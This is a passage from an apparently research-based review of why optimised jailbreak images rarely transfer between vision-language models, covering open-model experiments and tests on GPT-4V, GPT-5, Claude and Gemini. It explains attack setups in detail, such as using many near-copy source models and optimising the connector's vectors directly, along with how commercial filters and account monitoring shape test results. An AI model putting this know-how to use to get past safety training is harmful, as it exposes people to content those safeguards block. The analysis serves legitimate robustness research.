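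| How the target differed from the source | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two-stage training instead of one-stage | – | no transfer |

In the first comparison, the source model was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the three target models were trained on the same data plus one or both of two other datasets. The targets' scores correspond to a rise in the average rating from about 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4, compared with 4.5 for the source. The picture clearly affected the targets, but their answers were much less harmful or useful on average than the source's.

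In the second comparison, the team built an image on a version of a model that had seen its training data once, then tried it on versions of the same model trained for 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The effect was strongest on the two closest versions and had nearly gone by the third pass, when the image raised the score by only about 10 points. *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images* (2025) reports a similar weakness in images meant to trigger a chosen reply from a model and any fine-tuned copies of it, so that owners could recognise the copies. Images made by ordinary optimisation worked poorly on the copies.

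The team chose one of the nine near-copies as the target and built an image on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as the number of source models increased, and with eight the score came close to the maximum for every target except the two-stage model. The paper's main findings describe transfer between highly similar models as "only partially successful", which fits the results with one source better than those with eight.

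This result helps explain the earlier failure with groups of eight. Both experiments used the same number of sources, so the similarity between the sources and the target must have made the difference. But similarity alone was not enough, because one near-copy gave only partial transfer. The team had chosen the models closest to each target for the pairs, so going from two sources to eight added mostly less similar models, yet the score still rose.

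Schaeffer and colleagues have no formal definition of "highly similar", so a developer cannot use their result to determine in advance which models are close enough for a jailbreak to transfer. To repeat the eight-model result against the bookshop's assistant, an attacker would need several models almost identical to it. These would be difficult to find if the assistant had little in common with any public model, but easier if the shop had lightly fine-tuned a popular open model and other people had published their own versions of that model.

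### What two-stage training suggests about the connector

The exception among the near-copies is the best clue to where transfer fails. LLaVA models are usually trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector together with the language model. One-stage training skips the first stage. Karamcheti and colleagues found that skipping it saved 20 to 25 per cent of the training cost and slightly improved overall performance, so the two kinds of model have similar abilities.

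An image that jailbroke the one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart. Adding seven more near-copies as source models did not help. Both models had the same encoder and original language model. When joint training began, however, the two-stage model's connector had already learned from captions, while the one-stage model's connector was still randomly initialised. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore describe the extra stage as a different way of initialising the connector. They say the result "strongly suggests" that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

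This interpretation is plausible because two connectors can each allow a model to describe a photograph well while placing its patches at different points in the language model's space. An image optimised for one set of positions may then have no special effect when the other connector is used. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that connector training has lasting effects, since the modality gap after that stage closely predicted the gap after fine-tuning.

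But the evidence comes from only one two-stage model, and it differed from the one-stage model in more than its connector's starting values. Its first stage also used captioned images that the one-stage model was not trained on. Extra data alone seems an unlikely cause, because transfer partly survived when the team added other datasets to one-stage training. However, those datasets contained different material, and the models learned from them in joint training. A cleaner test would train two one-stage models on the same data in the same order and change only the random starting values of their connectors. If an image failed to transfer between them, those values would be the clear cause.

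### The same failure in Chameleon

Meta's Chameleon models use early fusion, so they have no connector between a separate encoder and a finished language model. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) tested whether images built on the 7-billion-parameter version would also jailbreak other models. The rounding in Chameleon's tokeniser prevents the usual gradient calculation of how to change the pixels, so the attack used two smooth approximations of the tokeniser, each producing a different type of image.

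They used 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Without an attack, Chameleon-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.5 per cent of them. A single image of the more effective type raised this to 72.5 per cent, even though the team had optimised it on other requests. They then tried the images on the larger Chameleon-30B and on a LLaVA-1.6 model built on Llama 3. For comparison, they tried text strings optimised on Chameleon-7B with GCG.

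| Attack built on Chameleon-7B | Unsafe answers, Chameleon-30B | Unsafe answers, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Optimised images | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Optimised text | 2.5–6.3% | 7.5–41.3% |

With 80 requests, the difference between 8.8 and 10.0 per cent is a single answer. The best text string raised LLaVA-1.6's rate by 32.5 percentage points, but another lowered it slightly. As in the tests on Prismatic models, text attacks transferred unevenly and image attacks hardly at all.

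However, the high success rates on Chameleon-7B depend on using the approximation instead of the real tokeniser. When Rando and colleagues ran the model normally, one type of image stopped working altogether. Since these images failed on Chameleon-7B itself, their failure on other models is uninformative. Images of the other type, each made for one request, still worked on 47.5 per cent of requests with the real tokeniser. They therefore provide a fair test of transfer, and they worked on 0 per cent of requests on Chameleon-30B and 10.0 per cent on LLaVA-1.6.

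Chameleon-30B was also a very hard target. It refused 98.8 per cent of the requests without any attack, and even the best text string produced unsafe answers to only five of the 80. Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests as well. An image could have made the larger model somewhat more likely to answer without overturning any refusal. If images do fail to transfer within the Chameleon family, differences between connectors cannot be the only reason transfer fails, but Chameleon-30B refuses too often for this test to show whether images transfer.

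### A conflicting report, and newer models

Niu and colleagues (2024), however, reported that images they built on versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke other open models, including LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues were unsure why the results differed but identified several weaknesses in that evidence. Niu and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it did not begin with a listed refusal phrase, and they did not report how often the targets answered without the attack. The success rate they reported against LLaVA was about 25 per cent, roughly the rate Schaeffer and colleagues found across their own models with no attack.

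Niu and colleagues had presented one request to a LLaVA model as an example of successful transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues also sent that request to the same model without any image, and it gave almost the same harmful answer. This one example cannot rule out transfer in the rest of Niu and colleagues' tests.

The 30 models attacked individually in the main study are now old, and they were small even when they were released. They have between 2 and 13 billion parameters, and most use language models from 2023 or early 2024. Most are also built in the same basic way, which should have made transfer easier than between models from unrelated developers. The repeated failures are therefore stronger evidence against transfer than one would expect from the number of models alone. Larger models, or models with extensive multimodal training, might represent images more similarly, but these experiments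 did not test that.

Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, provide a harmless comparison with some newer models. They optimised pictures to improve small models' answers to typed problems, including school mathematics. A picture made for Qwen3.5-0.8B did not help the larger Qwen3.5-2B on one set of mathematics problems, where its score fell from 73.7 per cent without the picture to 0.2 per cent with it.

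Most of the apparent failure came from the format of the answers. With the picture, the larger model's final number was correct 82.0 per cent of the time, up from 74.1 per cent without it, but the model no longer wrote the number in the required form. Something useful may therefore have transferred between the two sizes without showing in the strict score. The failure was more real for the older Qwen2-VL. With a picture made for the 7-billion-parameter version, the 2-billion-parameter version solved 26.2 per cent of the problems under the lenient count, down from 39.3 per cent without a picture.

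These experiments tested mathematics rather than refusal, so they cannot show whether jailbreaks transfer between recent models. They show that an image can change another model's behaviour without having the effect it was designed for. Claude's ratings of harm and usefulness are less sensitive to format than an exact-match test, but they could miss smaller effects that a better attack might build on.

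A further limit is that Schaeffer and colleagues used one standard optimisation method, which makes a set of harmful answers more probable, and varied the models far more than the method. They lacked the computing resources to try more sophisticated attacks and acknowledge that a different method might have given significantly different results. They "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", only that their own serious attempts to find them were largely unsuccessful.

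## Explanations of why optimised images rarely transfer

Images optimised to jailbreak one open model rarely work on another unless the two are near-copies, while optimised strings of text sometimes work on models from unrelated developers. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Different models may turn the same picture into different internal vectors. A successful image may depend so closely on the source model's parameters that it stops working when they change slightly. Or there may be so many possible images that the search finds one that works only on the source model.

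### Input space and representation space

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between attacks in input space and attacks in representation space. Input space holds what every model receives in the same form, such as a typed sentence, while representation space holds the vectors that a particular model computes from its input. They argue that an attack in input space can transfer to another model, but one in representation space generally cannot unless the two models arrange their vectors in the same way.

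Suppose two bookshops stock the same books but shelve them in different orders. A customer who requests a novel by its title will get the same book in both shops, but one who requests the fifth book on the third shelf will get the intended book only in the shop whose shelves they have seen.

Gupta and colleagues prove the distinction for a very simple network. A function $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a vector of $H$ numbers, and a list of weights $w$ turns that vector into the output:

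$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

A second network computes the same function but stores its vectors in different coordinates. An invertible matrix $Q$ describes the change:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w.$$

The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. This includes inputs that an attacker has altered. If the attacker changes $x$ to $x + \delta$, the second network's output is

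$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x+\delta) = w \cdot Q Q^{-1} \phi(x+\delta) = w \cdot \phi(x+\delta),$$

which is exactly the first network's output. The attack therefore does equal harm to both.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $d$ directly to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot d$. The second network's output changes by

$$\tilde w \cdot d = w \cdot (Qd).$$

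The two effects are equal for every possible $d$ only if $Q^\top w = w$, and an arbitrary $Q$ does not satisfy this condition.

For example, suppose $H = 2$ and the first network has $\phi(x) = (2, 5)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, so its output is 2. The second network's coordinates differ by a quarter-turn, so it stores the same input as $(5, -2)$ and has weights $(0, -1)$, which also give 2. If a change to the input moves the first network's vector to $(3, 5)$, the second network's vector becomes $(5, -3)$ and both outputs rise to 3. If the attacker instead adds $(1, 0)$ to both stored vectors, the first output rises to 3 but the second stays at 2.

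With more dimensions, an accidental match becomes very unlikely. For a change of limited size, the attacker does most harm to the first network by choosing $d$ in the direction of $w$. The transfer ratio $R$ is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, $R$ averages zero, and half the time the change pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction. The expected size of $R$ and the chance that it reaches a level $t$ are

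$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right).$$

LLaVA-1.5's connector produces vectors with $H = 4{,}096$ entries. The expected size is about 0.012, so the second network typically shows about 1.2 per cent of the effect. The chance that it shows even 10 per cent, in either direction, is below 3 in a billion.

### Why a picture might count as a representation

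Gupta and colleagues treat text as the input of a vision-language model and a picture as a disturbance of its internal vectors, even though an image file seems to belong to input space because every model receives it in the same form. A later version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, explains this more fully. Text enters through a shared tokeniser, while each model has its own connector for images, and nothing in training makes different models' connectors match.

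The algebra alone does not explain why optimised images rarely transfer. If two complete vision-language models gave the same answers for every possible picture, an optimised image would work equally well on both, however much their internal coordinates differed. The explanation also depends on the fact that models can agree about ordinary photographs and still respond differently to an optimised image. Only experiments can show whether connectors cause such disagreement.

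### What the experiments found

The cleanest test used ten image classifiers, each about 95 per cent accurate, that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pixels misled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were optimised against, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal vectors misled the original classifier but rarely the others, and optimising against several classifiers at once did not improve transfer. Changes to the first layer's vectors occasionally transferred, perhaps because the classifiers differed less at that layer.

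Gupta and colleagues then tested eight text-only language models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before a typed request. A soft prompt need not correspond to any words, so it acts directly in representation space. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost always failed on other models that use vectors of the same size. This result is less certain than the one for classifiers, because the strength of a soft prompt varied greatly between attempts, even on its source model.

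Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model, which the team had fine-tuned on three datasets. Many worked as well on other versions as on the version they were optimised on. The team also compared the vectors that pairs of models computed for the same text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for models that different developers had built independently.

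They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models place the same inputs in similar positions relative to one another. Rotating one model's vectors does not change this score. For independent models it ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. If the argument about $Q$ is right, CKA should be high and the cosine near zero, because the models would arrange the inputs in the same way and differ only in their coordinates. However, the high CKA values are weak evidence. The team used only 100 texts and vectors with thousands of entries, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores can be high by chance when vectors have many more entries than there are inputs.

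Text behaved more like a shared input. The success of the team's optimised text on other Prismatic models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It tended to work better on models whose language model came from the same family as those in the source models, and the choice of image encoder made little difference. The failures show that a shared input does not guarantee transfer.

The most relevant measurements concern the connector, where models with the same frozen encoder can first differ. Gupta and colleagues passed 100 small photographs through several vision-language models and found that the vectors pointed in quite different directions immediately after the connector. By the last layer, models built on the same language model had highly similar vectors again. CKA, a measure of similarity, was already high just after the connector for some groups of models, so the paper's conclusion that no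 two models were similar at that stage is too strong.

In a final experiment, the team skipped the pixels and the connector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These vectors did jailbreak other models, although someone who can only upload pictures could not use this attack. The language models responded to the same vectors in much the same way, so the likely obstacle to transferring images is that each connector turns the same picture into different vectors. For models that share a language model, this explanation fits better than a random rotation.

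*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested images meant to cause any wrong caption or answer, rather than to jailbreak the model. These images transferred well between models with related image encoders and poorly between models with unrelated ones, even when the language model was the same. If the damage occurs in the encoder, it will carry over to models with similar encoders, whatever the connector does. A jailbreak image has to produce a particular effect in the language model after the connector has transformed the image. The comparison is imperfect, because causing any error is easier than causing a specific harmful answer.

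Steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal state, offer another way to test the idea that models hold similar information in different coordinates. If the idea is right, estimating the change of coordinates between two models should make one model's steering vector work in the other. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that it usually does. A linear map fitted between two models' word vectors converted steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters for use in one with 8 billion. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also reports steering larger models with vectors from smaller ones, using a map learned from the models' internal states. Both methods require access to the internals of both models, so neither can transfer a vector to a closed model.

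Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. Different starting values and training data can give two models different functions as well as different coordinates. They tested only models with connectors. They suggest that images failed to transfer between Chameleon models because those models also represent images differently, but they did not measure this. Their similarity scores come from ordinary photographs, so the scores may be a poor guide to how two models represent an optimised image.

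### Narrow regions

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *FORCE*, based on how much change a successful image can tolerate. They optimised images on LLaVA-1.5-7B to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. The loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to that opening, so a loss near zero means the attack has worked. They then altered the image or the model slightly and recalculated the loss.

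Shifting the pixel values by 0.03 in the direction that raised the loss fastest increased the loss from nearly zero to above 0.28, enough to make the attack fail. Shifting the model's parameters by only 0.0002 also made it fail. The successful images therefore lie in narrow regions, and a target model whose parameters differ even slightly from the source model's may fall outside them.

Lin and colleagues blended the internal vectors of a successful optimised image with those of an ordinary one to see where in the network the attack is most fragile. In layer 31, near the end of the language model, the attack still worked when only 60 per cent of the blend came from the optimised image. In layer 11, it needed more than 90 per cent. Blends of two successful images kept working in the later layers but failed in the earlier ones. Successful images therefore seem to produce similar vectors in the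 later layers but different ones in the earlier layers, where small changes break the attack. The team found the same fragility in the early layers of InstructBLIP, another model built on Vicuna.

The attacks also came to depend on fine detail as optimisation continued. Partway through, success depended mainly on broad patterns, which carry most of a picture's content. Later it depended increasingly on rapid variation between neighbouring pixels, and removing one band of this fine detail could stop the attack. This detail has little to do with the picture's content, so two models trained to describe the same photographs are less likely to respond to it in the same way.

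Narrowness mainly helps explain why transfer fades between near-copies. Models from different developers differ by far more than 0.0002 and often have no corresponding parameters, so an image could fail to transfer between them even if the successful regions were wide. Moving the pixels in the most damaging direction is also a severe test, and an image might tolerate much larger changes in other directions. Lin and colleagues did not measure the width of these regions for text attacks, so their finding does not show that width explains the difference between text and images.

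### Too many possible images

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested another explanation when they reported their failures. An attacker who optimises a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has far fewer options than one who optimises an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colours per pixel and 256 levels per colour:

$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104}, \qquad 256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}894{,}000}.$$

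One conjecture is that images offer so many ways to jailbreak the source models that the search can succeed without finding a weakness other models share. Text offers fewer ways to succeed, so a successful string may be more likely to rely on a shared weakness. The conjecture would explain why every source model was jailbroken quickly, and why jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

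Stanislav Fort's *Multi-attacks* (2023) shows that pixels provide enough freedom to meet many requirements at once. Fort found single patterns of pixel changes that, when added to more than 100 pictures, made a classifier give each picture a wrong label chosen in advance. Making one image work on eight source models may add little difficulty by comparison, although producing a long harmful answer is a more complicated requirement than producing a label.

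Altered images transfer well between classifiers, so the number of possible images cannot fully explain why they rarely transfer between multimodal models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, they counted the independent directions in which changing the pixels caused an error. One network had about 44 on average, of which about 25 also misled a second network. Random combinations of the directions misled the first network 99 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, they found only about 15 directions, of which about two transferred.

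The attacks transferred because the networks' boundaries between digits were in similar places. In one comparison, an attack had to move an image an average of 1.64 units to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was about 0.32 units from the first. A slightly larger change therefore crossed both. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a set of digits on which attacks did not transfer between two simple kinds of model, so such similar boundaries are not inevitable.

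What matters for transfer is how much the successful images for two models overlap. Let $A$ be the set of images that jailbreak the source and $B$ the set that jailbreak the target. If the search were equally likely to find any image in $A$, the chance of transfer would be

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

This formula does not include the total number of possible images. A huge $A$ makes transfer unlikely only if most of $A$ lies outside $B$, and the degrees-of-freedom conjecture gives no reason to expect this.

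### How the explanations compare

Experiments on open models can partly distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how well each one accounts for the main findings on its own.

| Finding | Different connectors | Narrow regions | Too many possible images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images fail on unrelated models | Explains | Explains | Explains |
| Eight near-copies work as sources, eight varied models do not | Explains | Explains | Does not explain |
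| Transfer fades as the target trains for longer | Explains | Explains | Does not explain |
| Images fail between one-stage and two-stage models | Explains | Partly explains | Does not explain |
| One image jailbreaks eight models as quickly as one | Does not explain | Does not explain | Explains |
| Optimised text sometimes transfers | Explains | Not tested | Explains |
| Images that only disturb vision transfer between related encoders | Explains | Not tested | Does not explain |

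The comparison between the two kinds of source group is the hardest to reconcile with the degrees-of-freedom conjecture. Near-copies of one model impose similar requirements, so a group of them should restrict an image less than a group of eight varied models does. If transfer depended on the number of restrictions, the varied group would have produced the more transferable images, but its images failed on every model outside the group. A weaker form of the conjecture, in which hundreds of varied models would be enough to produce transferable images, could still be right, but nobody has tested that many.

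Transfer between near-copies fits the other two explanations. The near-copies' connectors start from the same values, so they probably turn a picture into similar vectors. An image that works on eight slightly different sets of parameters must work across a range wide enough to include all eight, and a ninth near-copy's parameters are likely to fall within that range.

Soft prompts still worked after up to 800 steps of fine-tuning on a language model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' images lost most of their effect after two more passes through the training data. These results need not conflict, because the two passes probably involved much more training than the 800 steps, and they changed the connector as well as the language model. Either narrow regions or changes to the connector could explain why the images became less effective.

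The explanations mostly describe different aspects of the small overlap between the sets $A$ and $B$. Different connectors help to explain why the sets lie in different places. The narrow regions describe the shape of $A$, and the number of possible images explains why the search seldom ends in the overlap. The connector explanation has the most direct support, because transfer appeared when the researchers removed the connector from the attack. A stronger test would attach the source model's connector to a target built on the same encoder and language model. If different connectors are the main obstacle, an image that previously failed on the target should then work.

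### Why text jailbreaks can transfer

The connector explanation implies that text jailbreaks should transfer when two language models process sentences similarly, even if their coordinates differ. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open language models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 known strategies to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each. They scored each reply for harm and usefulness, then used a prompt's average score as its strength and its highest score as its success.

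They measured similarity using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors in one model, did the same in a second model, and calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Rotating or rescaling a model's vectors does not change which prompts are closest, so two models can score highly even if their coordinates are completely different.

Across 380 ordered pairs of models, a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models were more similar. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between highly similar models, though they also transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between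 them. This suggests that similarity helps cause transfer, although the training could also have changed the model in other ways.

Text jailbreaks transferred between models with similar neighbourhoods, a property that does not depend on coordinates, whereas soft prompts transferred between models whose vectors pointed in the same directions. The algebra with $Q$ predicts this pattern.

Not all text jailbreaks transfer, however. Angell et al. (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, report that jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. Both are typed text, so a private connector cannot explain why cipher prompts fail to transfer. Angell et al. attribute the failure to quirks in how particular models handle ciphers. Lin and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for text or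 images. On five open models, optimised images succeeded more often than optimised text on two, less often on two and equally often on one, although the researchers allowed up to 100 different images per request.

### If larger models become more alike

If optimised images rarely transfer because models represent them differently, they could transfer more often as models become more alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even across different architectures and kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues warn that, if the hypothesis is right, attacks in representation space might one day work on many models at once.

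The evidence that models' representations converge is disputed. Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, because wider models have more entries per vector and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above this chance level. The apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations largely disappeared. Models still placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between them differed.

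Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may itself have removed the trend, because correcting the highest score across many layers can also remove real growth in similarity. Overall convergence therefore remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures compare different things as well as different scales, which makes the contrast between local and overall similarity hard to interpret. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from a common architecture rather than from learning.

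Even if two networks agreed on which inputs are neighbours, a representation-space attack might not transfer between them. In the example with two numbers, a quarter-turn preserves every distance between vectors, and therefore every neighbour, yet adding the same vector affects one network and not the other. Convergence of this kind would probably help text jailbreaks first.

Optimised images could also start to transfer if the whole path from pixels to answer became similar in different models. An image would then behave like any other shared input, and the models' internal coordinates would no longer matter. Better image understanding might make models more similar in this way, because they would have to agree about more pictures. But models that agree about photographs may still respond differently to the fine pixel detail on which optimised images rely. Gupta and colleagues leave the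 effect of model size to future work. To find out whether the protection is weakening, researchers would need to test image transfer between progressively larger models and compare how those models represent the optimised images.

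## From open models to commercial systems

Optimised images rarely transfer between open models, so they should rarely work on commercial systems either, and published tests mostly confirm this. It is much harder to establish why they fail, or how much evidence their failure provides about the system's safety.

### GPT-4V in 2024

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of open and commercial models in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*. They collected 1,445 harmful questions covering 11 safety policies, and tested 11 models with 29 text jailbreaks and three image jailbreaks. Two of the image jailbreaks, VisualAdv and ImageHijacks, use images that the team optimised on a source model, MiniGPT-4. The third, FigStep, puts the request into the picture as text, so it needs no source model. The table shows the share of questions for which Llama Guard classified the model's answer as harmful.

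| Target | No attack | FigStep | VisualAdv | ImageHijacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniGPT-4 (source) | 9.7% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.9% | 25.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 34.9% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 14.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4V | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The optimised images more than tripled the rate of harmful answers on MiniGPT-4. They raised or lowered it by less than 3 percentage points on the other four open models, and they produced no harmful answers on GPT-4V.

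Text jailbreaks transferred better than image jailbreaks, by a large margin on open models but a small one on GPT-4. Strings built with GCG on Guanaco, a small open language model, raised Vicuna's rate from 11.0 to 36.4 per cent. The most successful strings raised GPT-4's rate only from 0.7 to 2.4 per cent, about 25 more of the 1,445 questions. AutoDAN, a method that produces more readable text, beat GCG on most open models but drew at most one harmful answer from GPT-4. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had already learned to filter the templates AutoDAN starts from.

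Chen, Han and colleagues think the optimised images failed on GPT-4V mainly because they leave the typed question unchanged, so the model can refuse based on the text alone. This is probably part of the reason, but FigStep moves the harmful words out of the typed question, and GPT-4V still gave only one harmful answer.

A rate of zero also does not rule out a partial effect, because a moderate shift in the refusal threshold barely changes how often a model refuses plainly harmful questions. Such a shift would show more clearly on harmless requests that sound risky, but this test included none.

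### Optimised images on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

Lin and colleagues, who found that successful images lie in narrow regions, also measured how well such images transfer to commercial models from 2025. They built images on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a standard method and sent them to eight other models, along with plainly worded harmful requests from three collections. They allowed up to 100 images per request and counted the attack as successful if any image produced a reply that contained no standard refusal phrase and that a judge model rated harmful.

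| Target | One image, MaliciousInstruct | Up to 100 images, MaliciousInstruct | Up to 100 images, AdvBench | Up to 100 images, HADES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 26% | 61% | 35% | 70% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 53% | 84% | 26% | 49% |
| Idefics3-8B | 36% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
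| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 10% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

With up to 100 images, the attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time on the first three models, which share LLaVA-1.5's basic design. The rates were 1 to 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 4 to 16 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0 to 1 per cent for GPT-5. The commercial models received only about 100 requests from each collection, so even with a single success, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

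Lin and colleagues' own method, FORCE, searches for images that tolerate more change. It raised the average success rate on the three commercial models from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent. They describe this as an average improvement of 70 per cent, but that figure averages relative gains, several of which come from an increase from one success to two. They acknowledge that the method still falls short of a practical attack on these models.

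A larger gap is that the team gives no success rates for the same requests with unaltered images, so it is unclear how much the optimised pixels contributed. For GPT-5 this hardly matters, because the standard images cannot have added more than about one percentage point in this sample. For Gemini on HADES, the contribution could be anything up to 16 points. The comparison matters most for HADES, whose images begin as pictures related to the harmful request, so their content may have helped. The uncertainty is greatest for the first three open models.

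Two of the team's other results suggest that those models may have answered many of the requests anyway. When the researchers built the images on InstructBLIP instead of LLaVA-1.5, the rate on MaliciousInstruct fell from 61 to 43 per cent for LLaVA-1.6, but it changed little for Idefics3 (53 to 50 per cent) and not at all for Qwen2.5-VL (5 per cent) or Llama 3.2 Vision (1 per cent).

The researchers also added random noise to the FORCE images, up to the same strength as the attack's own pixel changes. The attack's success rate on Idefics3 stayed between 62 and 68 per cent, compared with 64 per cent without noise. They present this as evidence that the attack is robust, but Idefics3 might have answered many of these requests with almost any varied set of 100 images. Testing unaltered images with the same noise would help to distinguish between these explanations.

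A high baseline would also explain why these results look so different from those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who compared each optimised image with its unaltered version and found almost no transfer between open models.

The commercial model replies that Lin and colleagues reproduce as successful attacks are fairly mild. GPT-5 gives harm-reduction advice about cannabis products. Claude, asked about poisoning a bird, discusses licensed pest control and recommends a vet for a sick pet. Some of the few recorded successes may therefore be answers the companies would allow.

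### Five possible causes

An image optimised against LLaVA-1.5 could fail on a commercial system because the target has a different architecture and parameters, so the same pixels produce different internal vectors. The target may also have had stronger alignment tuning and refuse even when the image has some effect on its internal state. The company might resize or compress uploaded images, which removes some of the fine detail that optimised images can depend on. A separate filter could block the request or the answer, and the company may restrict an account that sends many suspicious requests.

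Someone outside the company usually sees only the final reply. If the bookshop's assistant responds to an optimised picture with "Sorry, I can't give away the ending", the customer cannot tell whether the picture had no effect, the model refused despite it, or a filter replaced a reply that named the murderer.

Lin and colleagues favour an architectural explanation. They classify Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL as early-fusion models and argue that these, like commercial models, convert images into tokens. Only a few weaknesses in token space would then correspond to changes an attacker can make to the pixels. But both open models have a separate image encoder, so neither is early-fusion by the architectural definition. The companies have not published the architectures of the three commercial models in enough detail to test the argument on them.

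Researchers can run the two open models without a company's filters or account monitoring, and transferred images still succeeded on only 1 to 5 per cent of requests from MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench. Low transfer therefore doesn't require either safeguard. However, both models differ from LLaVA-1.5 in alignment tuning and architecture, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

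There is even less evidence about image processing. The Idefics3 test showed that some random noise leaves success rates unchanged, but resizing and compression alter images differently. Images moved between open models also have to fit each model's input resolution, so some of this processing already affects the open-model results.

### What the companies disclose

Companies can separate some of these causes because they can test a model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both the model and the protections around it. To test image inputs, OpenAI gives the model forbidden requests that combine text and pictures and measures how often it responds safely. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

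These requests test whether the model detects harm in ordinary combinations of text and image. The card's section on jailbreaks covers adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, but does not mention optimised images. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker the company had not used to generate training data. Other attackers could adapt over several turns. When an attacker is allowed $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives unsafe help in none of them.

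OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the model in production, so the high refusal rates it reports for fixed prompts come from the model alone. An outside tester who sends the same prompts to the public service measures the model and the classifiers together.

Account monitoring further complicates outside tests. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people could send the same picture and question and receive different answers. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account might be flagged, and would then measure a stricter model than ordinary users get. Because these extra refusals come from the model itself, even a clear refusal by the model may not reflect its normal behaviour.

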